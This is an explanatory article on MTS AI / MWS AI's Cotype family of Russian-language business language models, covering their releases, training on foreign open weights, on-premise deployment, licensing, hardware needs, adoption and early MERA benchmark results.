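# Cotype, the Russian-language large language models of MTS AI

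## What Cotype is and which models carry the name

Cotype is a family of large language models (LLMs) that the Russian company MWS AI makes for business use. An LLM is a neural network that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. MWS AI is part of the telecom group MTS and was called MTS AI until 2025. The company's first language model for business, MTS AI Chat, appeared in 2024, and the third generation of Cotype followed in July 2026. The models work mainly in Russian. Corporate customers can run them on their own servers, and anyone can download the smallest, Cotype Nano.

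### MTS, MTS AI and MWS AI

Mobile TeleSystems, or MTS, is primarily a mobile operator. *Инвесторам и акционерам* (2025), its notice to investors and shareholders, reports more than 88 million mobile subscribers in Russia and Belarus. The group also sells fixed-line internet, television, financial services and media, so a language model for business had many possible users within the group, even without outside customers.

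MTS AI was the MTS group's artificial intelligence company. On 16 April 2025 MTS (2025) announced that it had combined its core IT businesses, including MTS AI, MTS Digital, MTS Cloud, MTS Big Data and the face-recognition firm VisionLabs, into a single company, MTS Web Services (MWS). MWS existed before the merger. MTS's *Technology and Other News* (2024) described it in May 2024 as a subsidiary with plans for new cloud services. Denis Filippov, who had run the Russian company SberDevices since 2022, took charge of artificial intelligence at the enlarged MWS.

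MTS still used the name "MTS AI" in its April announcement, but by 3 June Filippov was giving interviews as the head of MWS AI, a division of MTS Web Services, according to TASS's *MTS unveils AI assistant functioning as search engine*. The name therefore changed publicly at some point in those seven weeks.

### Some terms

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Larger models usually give better answers and need more expensive hardware. A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once. A contract longer than the window has to be split into parts first.

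Many companies fine-tune an existing base model, often from another developer, instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen data, such as instructions paired with good answers. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality.

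On-premise deployment means the customer runs the model on its own servers, so its documents stay there. Such a customer mostly wants answers from its own files, which were not in the model's training data. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the document store and passes what it finds to the model, which answers from those passages. An AI agent is a program in which a model uses tools such as a database or a calendar to carry out a task with several steps.

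Two Russian tests often come up in connection with Cotype. MERA is a Russian-language test suite with a public leaderboard, run under Russia's AI Alliance. In ru-llm-arena, also known as Ru Arena Hard, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

### The models, from MTS AI Chat to Cotype Pro 3

MTS AI offered MTS AI Chat to corporate clients as a tool for everyday office text. Andrey Kalinin, the chief executive at the time, said customers could use it alone or with the company's speech products. By September 2024 the company was presenting its business models as Cotype, and the Russian IT news site CNews treats the two names as one product. CNews' *MWS AI выпустила ИИ-модель Cotype Pro 3 для решения многошаговых агентских задач* (2026) links the word Cotype to a catalogue entry that covers both "Cotype LLM" and "MTS AI Chat". This is good evidence that the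 product was renamed, but it doesn't show how much of the original model remained in the first Cotype, since a developer can rename a model with or without retraining it.

The next release was Cotype Pro, or at least an updated version of it. MTS AI advertised a context of up to 20 pages, enough for a whole contract. MTS AI's *Latest Articles* lists Cotype Pro just below the news of a Tatar-language model from September 2024, which suggests a release in late summer that year. MTS AI gave no parameter count but said the model ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, it would have fewer than 40 billion parameters. Quantisation would allow more, so this is weak evidence of its size.

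The Tatar model was a version of the 8-billion-parameter Cotype Lite with an 8,000-token context window. According to Digital.tatarstan.ru, it was called Cotype Rehmet, from the Tatar for "thank you". MTS AI showed it at the Kazan Digital Week forum on 9–11 September and suggested archives, libraries and government offices as users. In an office that handles applications from the public, for instance, the model would extract the subject, the place and the applicant's details and pass them to a database. MTS AI also offered to build a Tatar model with up to 70 billion parameters and a 32,000-token window.

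Cotype Nano followed in November 2024, with 1.5 billion parameters and open weights. MTS AI meant it for writing and analysing Russian text, translating between Russian and English, and powering chatbots on devices as small as a laptop or phone.

In the first half of 2025, MTS AI began numbering Cotype generations with Cotype Pro 2. It raised the context window to 128,000 tokens and again did not disclose the parameter count. Before the third generation, the company announced one more model, Cotype VL (vision language), on its English-language news page, MWS AI's *News*, and presented it at the Finopolis 2025 forum. Cotype VL has 32 billion parameters and takes in images as well as text. It reads print and handwriting, and works in Russian, English, Chinese and other languages.

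On 15 July 2026 the company released Cotype Pro 3 and Cotype Light 3 (formerly spelled "Lite"), with 27 and 9 billion parameters. CNews reported that both handle text and images together, whereas the previous generation needed Cotype VL for images.

In the table, a dash stands where there is no figure to give.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Context window | Main purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
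| MTS AI Chat | 2024 | undisclosed | – | office writing, summaries, company search | MTS AI |
| Cotype Pro | about late summer 2024 | undisclosed | 32,000 tokens | long documents, internal search | MTS AI |
| Cotype Lite (Tatar version) | September 2024 | 8 billion | 8,000 tokens | extracting and summarising information | MTS AI |
| Cotype Nano | November 2024 | 1.5 billion | 32,000 tokens | text work on small devices | MTS AI |
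| Cotype Pro 2 | first half of 2025 | undisclosed | 128,000 tokens | assistants, later agents | MTS AI |
| Cotype VL | 2025 | 32 billion | – | documents and screens with images | MWS AI |
| Cotype Pro 3 | July 2026 | 27 billion | – | agents, with text and images | CNews |
| Cotype Light 3 | July 2026 | 9 billion | – | agents, with text and images | CNews |

The 32,000-token figure for Cotype Pro comes from MWS AI's product page, *Cotype*, while the figure given at launch was "20 pages". The two match exactly at the rate the company used for its Tatar model, where it equated 8,000 tokens with about five pages, or 1,600 tokens a page. But the company has used very different rates for other releases. For Nano, it equated 32,000 tokens with about 45 pages. For Pro 2, it equated 128,000 tokens with about 900,000 characters, or some 500 pages of 1,800 characters, which is only about 256 tokens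 a page. Tatar probably takes more tokens than Russian, but hardly six times as many, so the models are best compared by token count rather than page count.

### The stated design goals

MWS AI describes Cotype on its product page as "designed to enhance text processing, information retrieval, and data analysis for businesses". The individual announcements are more concrete than this broad description and repeat the same few promises.

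The earliest intended uses were office writing and document search. MTS AI Chat was meant to write job descriptions, job adverts and business letters, summarise correspondence and call transcripts, and fill in deal records in a customer database. MTS AI also proposed training a company's search system to answer questions about internal rules and past projects. The product page now advertises a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) module for this, along with connections to email, internal databases and the task tracker Jira.

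MTS AI began promoting low hardware requirements with Cotype Pro, which it said needed one graphics processor where "competing solutions" needed four. It did not name the competitors, so nobody can check the comparison. Nano lowered the requirements much further, to the level of a phone.

MTS AI's most consistent promise is that customers can keep their data in-house. It made this promise when announcing MTS AI Chat, the Tatar Cotype Lite, Pro 2 and VL, and specified that Pro 2 needs no connection to external servers. The company has been less consistent about how much work installation takes. On its product page, it promises a model that is ready to use once installed, with no fine-tuning, but in the announcements of MTS AI Chat and VL it offers further training on the client's data where necessary. Both can be true if only some customers need the extra training, as a bank with unusual documents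 probably would.

### From writing to assistants to agents

In the early uses, a person asks for a text, the model drafts it, and the person decides what to do with the draft. With Pro 2, MTS AI published a plan to move away from this in two steps during 2025 and 2026, building first assistants and then agents for seven industries: the public sector, banks, manufacturing, retail, telecom, medicine and IT.

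Dmitry Markov, the executive director, said that to work as agents, models still needed a long-term memory for a user's preferences and past conversations, and better planning for tasks with many steps. He also wanted models that could analyse surveillance video or readings from factory sensors, for example to predict a breakdown. Sergei Ponomarenko, who directed the company's LLM products, added that an agent has to give structured answers that other systems can process. A person can usually work out what a slightly garbled reply means, but an agent's output often goes to another program, where one missing field can halt the whole task.

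In June 2025, MWS AI launched two assistants built on Cotype Pro 2. One searches documents. Filippov told TASS that the system finds the information relevant to a user's request and passes it to the generative model, which writes the response. This is effectively retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant searches by meaning rather than by keyword, so it can find the right file even when the question is imprecise, and its answer links to the sources. The other assistant does analytics. Ordinarily a manager asks an analyst, who writes a query in the database language SQL, checks the data and prepares a report. With the assistant, the manager asks in plain words and gets the report directly. Unlike agents, both assistants leave it to a person to act on the result.

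Cotype VL can read screens, which removed one obstacle to using a model to operate office software, since much of that software exists only as windows and buttons. At the launch, Filippov similarly described vision language models as key to assistants capable of "interacting autonomously with various corporate system and application interfaces", in MWS AI's words.

By July 2026, CNews was describing Pro 3 and Light 3 as models for building industrial AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without human participation. The company had therefore released models meant for agents within the period it had named.

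MWS AI Cowork, an agent for office staff, followed on 27 October. According to CNews' *MWS AI выпустила универсального ИИ-агента для решения офисных задач в периметре компании* (2026), it plans and carries out tasks with a company's files, websites and applications, within the access rights of the user it acts for. An employee can save instructions for a monthly report, including the data sources and the format, and then ask for the October report. MWS AI predicts that the agent will handle up to 90% of repetitive office tasks that involve information. Cowork does not depend on Cotype, since customers can also run it on models from the Russian companies Sber and Yandex or on open foreign models.

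### Products that are not Cotype models

Cowork is a program that can use Cotype, and several of the company's other products are also easy to confuse with Cotype. When MTS listed the AI services of the enlarged MWS in April 2025, it grouped Cotype with Cotype Nano and listed the other services separately.

Kodify, a line of assistants for programmers, is the product most likely to be confused with Cotype. Kodify 2, from MTS AI, has 7 billion parameters and a 32,000-token window and supports 90 programming languages. The smaller Kodify Nano, which MWS AI released as an open assistant, has 1.5 billion parameters, handles up to 32,000 tokens and runs on a laptop. Cotype Nano has the same parameter count and token limit, so readers can tell which of the two a report is about only by the first word of the name.

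Audiogram turns speech into text and text into speech. The company has sold it together with its language models since MTS AI Chat. Audiogram transcribes a call, and the language model summarises the transcript. WordPulse, which MWS AI also lists separately from Cotype, analyses recorded speech. MWS GPT is a platform for managing language models, not a model itself. Companies create and run their own agents on the MWS AI Agents Platform, the subject of CNews' *MWS AI научила платформу ИИ-агентов читать сканы, запоминать правила компании* (2026).

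The newest addition is a different kind of model, an open encoder for Russian and English. MWS AI trained it from scratch and published it on 26 November 2026, as CNews reported in *МТС создала с нуля ИИ-модель для поиска по документам и классификации текстов* (2026). An encoder converts a text into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the content, so that a program can find related passages by comparing numbers. It does not generate text. In a RAG system, the encoder would do the searching, and a language model such as Cotype would write the answer.

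## How Cotype models were trained for Russian

Some companies train a Russian language model from scratch. Others do less work by adapting an existing multilingual model, either by training it further on a large amount of Russian text or only by fine-tuning it on Russian instructions. MWS AI builds Cotype on foreign open models rather than training it from scratch, but Cotype Nano is the only model in the family whose base has been publicly named.

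### Three routes to a Russian model

GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sber, is an example of training from scratch. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes an open version with 20 billion parameters, which uses about 3.3 billion of them for each token. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, took 9.5 trillion tokens. The team also built a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and chose it from more than a hundred candidates with Russian as the main concern. In September 2026, CNews reported that Yandex had opened Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it also trained entirely from scratch.

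A Russian model trained from scratch can still use more English text than Russian. GigaChat's web text was about 64% English and about 26% Russian. The Russian portion was roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, far more than most developers use to adapt an existing model.

T-Bank's T-pro is an adapted model. Its first version started from Qwen 2.5, a model family from China's Alibaba, according to *T-pro-it-1.0*, the model card from the bank's technology company, T-Tech. T-Tech trained it on 100 billion tokens of Russian data mixed with English, the base model's main language, and then on 40 billion tokens that included instructions. It then fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens of instructions and another billion to make the answers more helpful.

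The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters that work on each. Fine-tuning T-pro on those last 2 billion tokens therefore took about a seventieth of the computing used to adapt it on 140 billion. GigaChat's pre-training used 68 times as many tokens as T-pro's adaptation but took only about seven times as much computing, because T-pro uses about ten times as many parameters per token as the open GigaChat model. These comparisons exclude Alibaba's training of Qwen, which T-Tech didn't have to pay for.

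The cheaper training routes teach a model less about Russia. On RUBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian, the GigaChat team measured 0.675 for their open model, 0.583 for T-lite, T-Bank's smaller adaptation of Qwen 2.5, and 0.373 for Qwen 2.5 itself. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the order was reversed, with GigaChat at 0.462, T-lite at 0.592 and Qwen at 0.704. The models also differ in other ways, and the GigaChat team was testing its own product, but the pattern makes sense because a model learns more Russian facts from more Russian text, and a strong foreign base already has skills that are expensive to reproduce.

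Adaptation can also reduce the number of tokens needed per word. Tokenizers designed mainly for other languages split Russian words into many short pieces, which slows answers and fills the context window sooner. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2026) describes how T-Tech replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones for the second version of its T-pro model. On Wikipedia text in eight Cyrillic languages, the average fell from 3.63 tokens per word to 2.71, slightly below GigaChat's 2.89. At those rates, a 32,000-token window holds about 11,800 words instead of 8,800. The model then had to learn to use the new tokens, so T-Tech trained it on another 40 billion tokens of data.

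Fine-tuning on instructions mostly changes style: whether the model replies in Russian, how formal it is, and whether it produces a business letter or a summary in the expected form. It can add some facts, but a few thousand example answers teach a model far less than a large collection of text. Adaptation and fine-tuning aren't sharply distinct. T-pro 2.0, for example, was adapted on 40 billion tokens of instructions with answers, which worked better on a Russian mathematics test than a mixture that included ordinary text. This counts as adaptation because of the amount of training and the new tokenizer.

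### Cotype Nano's two stages

Nano has the best-documented training of any Cotype model. MTS AI described it as based on the Qwen 2.5 architecture. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the company publishes as MTSAIR, *Cotype-Nano* has the tag "qwen2".

MTSAIR almost certainly built Nano on Alibaba's trained Qwen weights. A developer could copy Qwen's architecture and train new weights, but the training method makes this very unlikely. MTSAIR first trained only the MLP layers, on mathematics and code, and then the entire model on internal and open synthetic instruction datasets. Training only some of the layers makes sense if the others already work, so Nano must have started from trained weights.

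Qwen 2.5 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and alternates two kinds of layer. In the attention layers, each token picks up information from the tokens before it, which lets the model connect a pronoun to a name three sentences earlier. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, then process each token separately. They hold most of the weights, and researchers often associate them with stored facts and learned patterns.

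In the first stage, MTSAIR trained the MLP layers on mathematics and code and left Alibaba's attention layers unchanged. Mathematics and code give a model practice in exact, step-by-step work, and the answers are comparatively easy to check. In the second stage, MTSAIR trained all the weights on synthetic instructions, meaning that a program, usually another language model, wrote at least part of them. MTSAIR did not disclose how much data it used in either stage or which model wrote the instructions.

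MTSAIR didn't explain the order, but there are good reasons for it. A model tends to lose some of its earlier abilities when it trains on narrow material, and leaving the attention layers unchanged limits this loss. The last stage also has the most influence on how a model answers, so if mathematics and code had come last, Nano might have lost some of the conversational, helpful style it learned from the instructions. T-Tech also trained the first T-pro on instructions and helpfulness last.

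Neither stage seems to be the kind of adaptation T-Tech did. The published description includes no long training on ordinary Russian text and no new tokenizer, so Nano probably splits Russian words into the same pieces as Qwen 2.5. Given Nano's purpose, some of its instructions must have been in Russian, but much of its Russian probably came from Alibaba's training of Qwen 2.5. Nano therefore fits best among models that developers have only fine-tuned, though if its instruction set was very large, it would be closer to T-pro 2.0.

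### The unnamed bases of the larger models

In the November 2026 announcement of its text encoder, published by the technology magazine Computerra, MWS AI said that it trains the Cotype family on its own data using the weights of foreign open models. The company didn't name those models or their countries.

The same paragraph of the announcement is easy to misread as claiming that Cotype was built from scratch. It begins with MTS's statement that it has developed its own AI models from scratch since 2019, but the examples given are speech and computer vision models. Cotype comes afterwards, with the sentence about foreign weights.

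That sentence describes the company's current practice without listing individual releases. It clearly applies to the current generation, Cotype Pro 3 and Cotype Light 3. It probably applies to the older models too, since a company that had trained a large language model from scratch would have had good reason to advertise it. In 2025, the GigaChat team, who work for a competitor, also described Cotype as not fully pre-trained on Russian texts, although GigaChat would not meet that standard either.

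A Cotype model's parameter count is not enough to identify its base model. Cotype Light 3, for example, has 9 billion parameters, but the GigaChat team's comparison alone includes two foreign open models of that size, Google's Gemma 2 and the Chinese model Yi 1.5. A match in size would only be a reason to compare other details, such as the tokenizer or the exact dimensions of the layers.

| Model | Base model | Training the company has described |
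|---|---|---|
| Cotype Nano | Qwen 2.5 | MLP layers on mathematics and code, then the whole model on instructions |
| Cotype Lite (Tatar version) | probably foreign and open, unnamed | a dataset translated from Russian into Tatar |
| Cotype Pro | probably foreign and open, unnamed | "two-stage fine-tuning" |
| Cotype Pro 2 | probably foreign and open, unnamed | – |
| Cotype VL | probably foreign and open, unnamed | Russian-language documents with visual content, and synthetic data |
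| Cotype Pro 3 and Light 3 | foreign and open, unnamed | – |

MTS AI credited the quality of Cotype Pro to a "unique two-stage fine-tuning method" and to benchmarks its own specialists developed. It did not explain what happened in either stage, what data it used or what made the method unique. T-Tech also fine-tuned the first T-pro in two steps, so having two stages is not unusual. Cotype Nano, released a few months after Pro, had two stages as well. MTS AI may have used a similar method for both models, but it never said so.

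### Teaching Cotype Tatar and visual documents

The Tatar version of Cotype Lite, from September 2024, shows how MTS AI adds a language for which it has little material. The company compiled a Russian dataset, translated it into Tatar, and had native speakers and experts in Turkic languages check both the data and the model's answers. Markov, the executive director, said the company wanted to support Russia's linguistic diversity and show that it could adapt its models to unusual tasks. It offered to do the same for other regional languages.

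Translation lets a developer reuse examples that already work. T-Tech also translated English reasoning problems into Russian for T-pro 2.0. But the translated Tatar examples cover only the topics in the Russian ones, and the model may pick up Russian phrasing. Native speakers can correct awkward sentences, but their corrections don't add topics missing from the original dataset. It is hard to judge how much this mattered for Cotype Lite, because MTS AI gave neither the size of the dataset nor the method of translation. MTS AI intended the model to extract names and subjects from applications, and a narrow dataset may have been enough for that.

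To train Cotype VL, MWS AI collected more than 150,000 Russian-language documents with visual content from finance, industry, IT, telecom and healthcare. They included scanned contracts, spreadsheets and technical drawings, where an element's position on the page is part of its meaning. The company also used handwritten notes, school exercise books, receipts and medical tests, as well as postcards and certificates that mix print with handwriting. To teach the model to read interfaces, it used screenshots of business software, engineering programs and MTS's own apps.

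MWS AI then built a tool that generates synthetic data from real examples. Developers can use such a tool to produce many versions of a form with different names and amounts when the originals are scarce or confidential. The company said it had removed personal details from the data it took from open sources.

This collection is valuable because foreign developers are unlikely to have many Russian exercise books or clinic forms, but it is small compared with the text used for adaptation. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per document, 150,000 documents would total 1.5 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what T-Tech used to adapt the first T-pro. MWS AI did not say how much synthetic data it added, so the full training set could be much larger.

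### The encoder trained from scratch

Unlike the Cotype models, the text encoder is not built on a foreign model. It has 34 million parameters, while Nano has about 44 times as many and Cotype Pro 3 nearly 800 times as many. A company can afford to do all the training for a model this small itself. According to the announcement in Computerra, the encoder's context window of 8,000 tokens holds about 4,000 Russian words, or about two tokens per word.

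For a larger encoder, with 149 million parameters, MWS AI returned to adapting an existing model, training the multilingual mmBERT further on a large collection of Russian and English text. Anton Kabaev, a technical lead at the company, recommended the encoders partly because customers could fine-tune them instead of paying for pre-training. MWS AI probably uses foreign weights for Cotype to save the same cost.

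### Is Cotype Nano a Russian model?

From a user's point of view, Nano can be called Russian because it is meant for Russian text and a Russian company chose the examples that shaped its answers. It also doesn't depend on Alibaba for daily use, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them on a computer in Russia even if Alibaba stops publishing models.

The case against building Nano on a foreign model is that its abilities depend on Alibaba's work. Alibaba designed the network and did the expensive training, and MTS AI can't repeat that work or inspect all the text behind it. If the base model gives wrong answers about Russian history or law, fine-tuning may correct only some of them. MTS AI would also need another foreign release, or a much larger budget, to build a successor on a better base. Even the Russian training examples in such a project can come from a foreign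 model. T-Tech, for instance, used a larger Qwen model to rewrite all the answers in the 40-billion-token dataset for T-pro 2.0.

In July 2026 Russia's State Duma passed a law creating "sovereign" and "national" statuses for large AI models, as the legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ*. Two weeks earlier, Oleg Kapranov (2026) reported the government's criteria in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ*. A sovereign model has to be developed entirely in Russia, while a national model may use open-source components if a Russian developer determines its essential characteristics. Both have to store and process their data in Russia, and both get priority access to state support.

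These criteria concern who made a model, not the language of its training text. Alexander Antipov (2026), in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, matched Sber with the sovereign category, even though most of the web text used to train its open GigaChat model was English.

Nano is probably too small to be a candidate for sovereign or national status, and its Chinese base would rule out sovereign status anyway. Whether it could be national depends on which characteristics count as essential. MTS AI has a fair claim if the essential characteristic is how the model behaves with users, since it retrained all the weights for that purpose, but the architecture and most of the model's knowledge came from Alibaba. The same question matters more for Cotype Pro 3, which MWS AI also builds on foreign weights and sells to large organisations.

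## How Cotype can be run and who has taken it up

A company can sign a contract with MWS AI to run one of the closed Cotype models on its own servers, or it can download Cotype Nano for free. Its documents can stay in-house either way, but a customer with a closed model depends much more on the vendor.

### Closed models and downloadable weights

On its product page, MWS AI promises that a customer's data and the results of any training stay within the customer's infrastructure. It gives prices only on request. A customer can connect the model to its own systems, but changes to the model itself probably go through the vendor, as with the Tatar version of Cotype Lite.

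A customer running a closed model has the weights on its own servers but doesn't necessarily have the right to copy them to a subsidiary or keep using them after the contract ends. Nano can be used without a contract.

| | Closed model on the customer's servers | Cotype Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | the model's answers; anything more depends on the contract | weights, settings and tokenizer, but not the training data |
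| Change | connections and documents; further training by agreement | anything, including the weights |
| Move | as the contract allows | to any computer that can run it |
| Keep private | documents and questions, if nothing connects to outside services | documents and questions, if the user runs it locally |

Running a model on-premise stops documents from leaving the company, but it doesn't control who sees them inside. If an assistant searches the personnel files for anyone who asks, an employee could use it to look up a colleague's salary, so the search program has to check each user's access rights.

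Nano's privacy also depends on where it runs. The hosting service Featherless offers the model (*MTSAIR/Cotype-Nano*, 2024), and anyone who uses it there sends their text to another company.

### What "open" means for Nano

MTSAIR lists Nano's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model without paying a fee, as long as they pass on the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The permission is irrevocable, so a company that builds a product on Nano wouldn't lose its rights if MWS AI later stopped offering the model under this licence.

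The Nano repository also contains a document called "Apache License MTS AI", which was missing from an earlier version. It may be the standard Apache 2.0 text with the company's name filled in, which would fit MTS AI's description of Nano at launch as having "a license for commercial use". But a licence based on Apache 2.0 can have different terms. Liquid AI, another model developer, changed a few parts of Apache 2.0 to create its *LFM License*, which ends the right to commercial use once a company's annual revenue exceeds $10 million. Any business that plans to sell something built on Nano should therefore read the MTS AI document rather than rely on the Apache label.

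Outside developers can use the published files to run Nano and train it further, but they can't reproduce it or check what its instruction data contained, because the files don't include the training data or MTS AI's training code. "Open weights" is therefore a more accurate description of Nano than "open-source", the term MWS AI uses on its product page.

### Memory and speed

A model needs about 2 GB for each billion parameters at the usual two bytes per parameter. *MTSAIR-Cotype-Nano-MLX-GGUF*, a copy of Nano converted to another file format by outside developers at MLX Community, has 1.54 billion parameters, which gives about 3.1 GB. This matches the 3.09 GB file that MTSAIR published.

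| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotype Nano | 1.54 billion | 3.1 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Cotype Light 3 | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Cotype Pro 3 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Cotype VL | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |

These figures are calculated from the parameter counts and are not hardware requirements from MWS AI. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Pro 3 would fit on an 80 GB A100 and leave about 26 GB for this, while Light 3 would fit on a 24 GB graphics card and leave only 6 GB.

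The figures in the last column are minimums, since quantised files usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The weights in MTSAIR's own compressed version, *Cotype-Nano-4bit*, take up 1.14 GB rather than 0.8 GB. *MTSAIR.Cotype-Nano-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies from the outside developer DevQuasar, includes one as small as 676 MB, with a greater risk of reduced quality.

MTS AI claimed that the first Cotype Pro needed only one A100, while competitors needed four graphics processors. This would not show that Cotype was more efficient, because the competing models may have been larger. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size MTS AI offered for Tatar, needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for a single A100.

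MTS AI gave Nano's speed as about 190 tokens per second on an A100 and 9.5 on a phone with a Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 processor. A 300-token answer, perhaps a hundred Russian words, would take about 1.6 seconds on the A100 and 32 seconds on the phone. The phone's rate of about three words a second is close to reading speed, so a short reply would be comfortable to read as it appears. Long documents are less practical on a phone because the model has to process the whole text before it can start answering.

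MTS AI gave Pro 2's speed only as 40% faster than the previous version, which isn't enough to calculate how long an answer takes.

### A document query, step by step

Suppose an employee wants to know how long before a business trip to request an advance. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the query could go like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the company's rules into short passages. An encoder converts each passage into an embedding, and the program stores the results.
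2. The employee types the question, and the encoder converts it into an embedding too.
3. The program compares the embeddings and picks the closest passages that the employee has the right to read. One of them, from the travel policy, says that staff must apply for funds at least three working days before departure. The search can find it even though it doesn't contain the word "advance".
4. The program gives Cotype the question and, say, five passages of 400 tokens each, with an instruction to answer only from them. This takes a little over 2,000 tokens, a small part of a 32,000-token window.
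5. Cotype writes that the employee has to apply three working days ahead, and the program adds a link to the policy.

According to CNews, MWS AI's own encoder could do this search once a customer had trained it on company data. The encoder came out more than a year after MWS AI's first document assistant, so that assistant must originally have used a different search method.

When the assistant launched, MWS AI said the amount of connected data had almost no effect on how quickly the assistant processed a query. This is plausible, because Cotype reads only the selected passages, however large the archive is. A larger archive can still make the answers worse, since it contains more passages that look relevant but aren't. If the search picks an old version of the travel policy, Cotype may write a confident, wrong answer with a genuine link, which at least lets the employee check the date.

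### From pilots to products

MTS AI was testing a language model with customers before adopting the Cotype name. According to www1.ru's *MTS AI to start testing its neural network in Russia* (2023), Dmitry Markov said the company had already started three pilot projects. The model was meant to search a knowledge base and extract data from phone calls for customer service.

When MTS AI released the first Cotype Pro, it reported more than 10 pilot projects in businesses and government agencies. These organisations used the model to search internal documents, write technical instructions and letters, summarise meetings, and adapt website text for search engines. MTS AI did not name these customers.

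MTS AI also found a partner, the systems integrator K2Tech, to install the model for large companies. K2Tech was to build products on Cotype for areas such as human resources, document management and manufacturing, and connect them to customers' existing software. The announcement confirms that Cotype was previously called MTS AI Chat. In it, MTS AI also advertised a first place on the MERA leaderboard.

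MTS AI tested Pro 2 for three months before releasing it. The model sorted support requests at a bank and wrote event descriptions for MTS Live, an events service. Both are sensible first uses because a person can easily correct a misdirected request or a clumsy description. MTS Live belongs to the same group as MTS AI and the bank is unnamed, so the trial doesn't show how much outside demand there was. MTS AI said the tests confirmed that Pro 2 works with RAG, but it gave no results specific to the trial, such as the share of requests sent to the right department.

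In June 2025, MWS AI launched its two assistants built on Pro 2, after testing them in three kinds of department. In customer support, an assistant sorted requests and suggested replies to the operators. Lawyers could use one to search old contracts and review case law. In production, an assistant analysed defects from engineers' written descriptions and compared the work with official procedures. MWS AI didn't say which companies took part or how often the suggestions were right.

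MWS AI Cowork, the office agent from October 2026, can run on Cotype or, as CNews reported, on competitors' models, so customers who buy it don't necessarily buy Cotype too.

The agent is still changing quickly. CNews' *MWS AI научила ИИ-агента Cowork уточнять задачи* (2026) reported on 3 December that Cowork now asks for missing details before it starts. The earlier version might have filled in the gaps itself if, for example, an employee requested a presentation on the quarter's results without naming the audience or the number of slides. The update also added a test version of a Gmail connection. Companies that chose Cowork to keep everything on their own servers may not want this, since Gmail messages are on Google's servers.

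Luxms, a Russian developer of business analytics software, became a partner of MWS AI in October 2026. CNews' *MWS AI и ГК Luxms заключили соглашение о сотрудничестве* (2026) describes a Luxms platform on which customers can change the language model while keeping their tools and access rights. As with Cowork, this makes Cotype easier both to try and to replace.

### The company's savings figures

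On its Cotype product page, MWS AI reports a 20% saving in employee time from summaries of video meetings. For a system that answers staff questions, it reports 30% fewer inquiries to the human resources department and a 20% rise in employee satisfaction. It also says that the analysis of online meetings "saves up to 4 hours" of employee time.

These are the company's own figures, and it published no method for them. It doesn't say how many people took part, what it compared them with, or whether the four hours are per week or per month. The third case also includes 95% transcription accuracy, which mainly measures speech recognition rather than Cotype.

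MWS AI expects an active user who applies the Cowork agent to 90% of tasks to save at least an hour a day, worth about 263,000 roubles a year. That is an eighth of the 2.1 million roubles a year (175,000 a month) that it assumes an employee costs, because an hour is an eighth of the working day. The arithmetic is correct, but the hour saved is an assumption.

An annual licence costs between 6 million and 20 million roubles, depending on configuration and number of users. On the company's assumptions, the cheapest licence would pay for itself with about 23 active users and the most expensive with about 76. The real numbers would be higher, because these estimates leave out the cost of hardware and the time people spend checking the agent's work.

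### Reception

There is little independent evidence of what customers think of Cotype. Most of the information about how it is used came from MWS AI or its partners, and the business press largely repeated the company's description of Cowork. A customer's error rates, or its reasons for choosing Cotype over GigaChat, would be far more informative than another partnership announcement.

Developers have shown modest interest in Nano. A few months after its release, the model had 49 likes on Hugging Face and the company's 4-bit version had 11. The MLX Community page listed four quantised versions of Nano, but MLX Community's own copy had only 17 downloads in a month, and the DevQuasar set had no likes. These counts are weak evidence of how many people use Nano today, because they date from the first months after release and exclude anyone who copied the files elsewhere. Open weights did let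 other developers adapt Nano to more kinds of hardware.

The clearest assessment of Cotype by researchers is critical. *GigaChat Family*, a paper by the competing GigaChat team, groups Cotype with Yandex's models as proprietary systems that "lack transparency regarding their training methodologies and architectural details". The criticism is fair for the larger Cotype models but less so for Nano, which had already been public for months, along with its architecture and an outline of its training.

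## How Cotype scores against Russian and foreign models

The best public evidence of Cotype's quality comes from MERA, a Russian test suite. In December 2024, an experimental Cotype model scored almost as well on it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May. Most published comparisons of later Cotype models come from MTS AI's own tests.

### How MERA works

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the suite, which had 21 tasks. The total score is the average of the task scores, weighted equally. If a task has several measures, its score is their average. Four tasks on ethics and toxic language don't count towards the total.

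The total score in current MERA entries weights 15 tasks equally. In *Cotype (preview)* (2024), MERA's entry for the experimental model, the task scores average 0.633, which is the published total. A model that gains 0.15 on one task therefore gains 0.01 overall.

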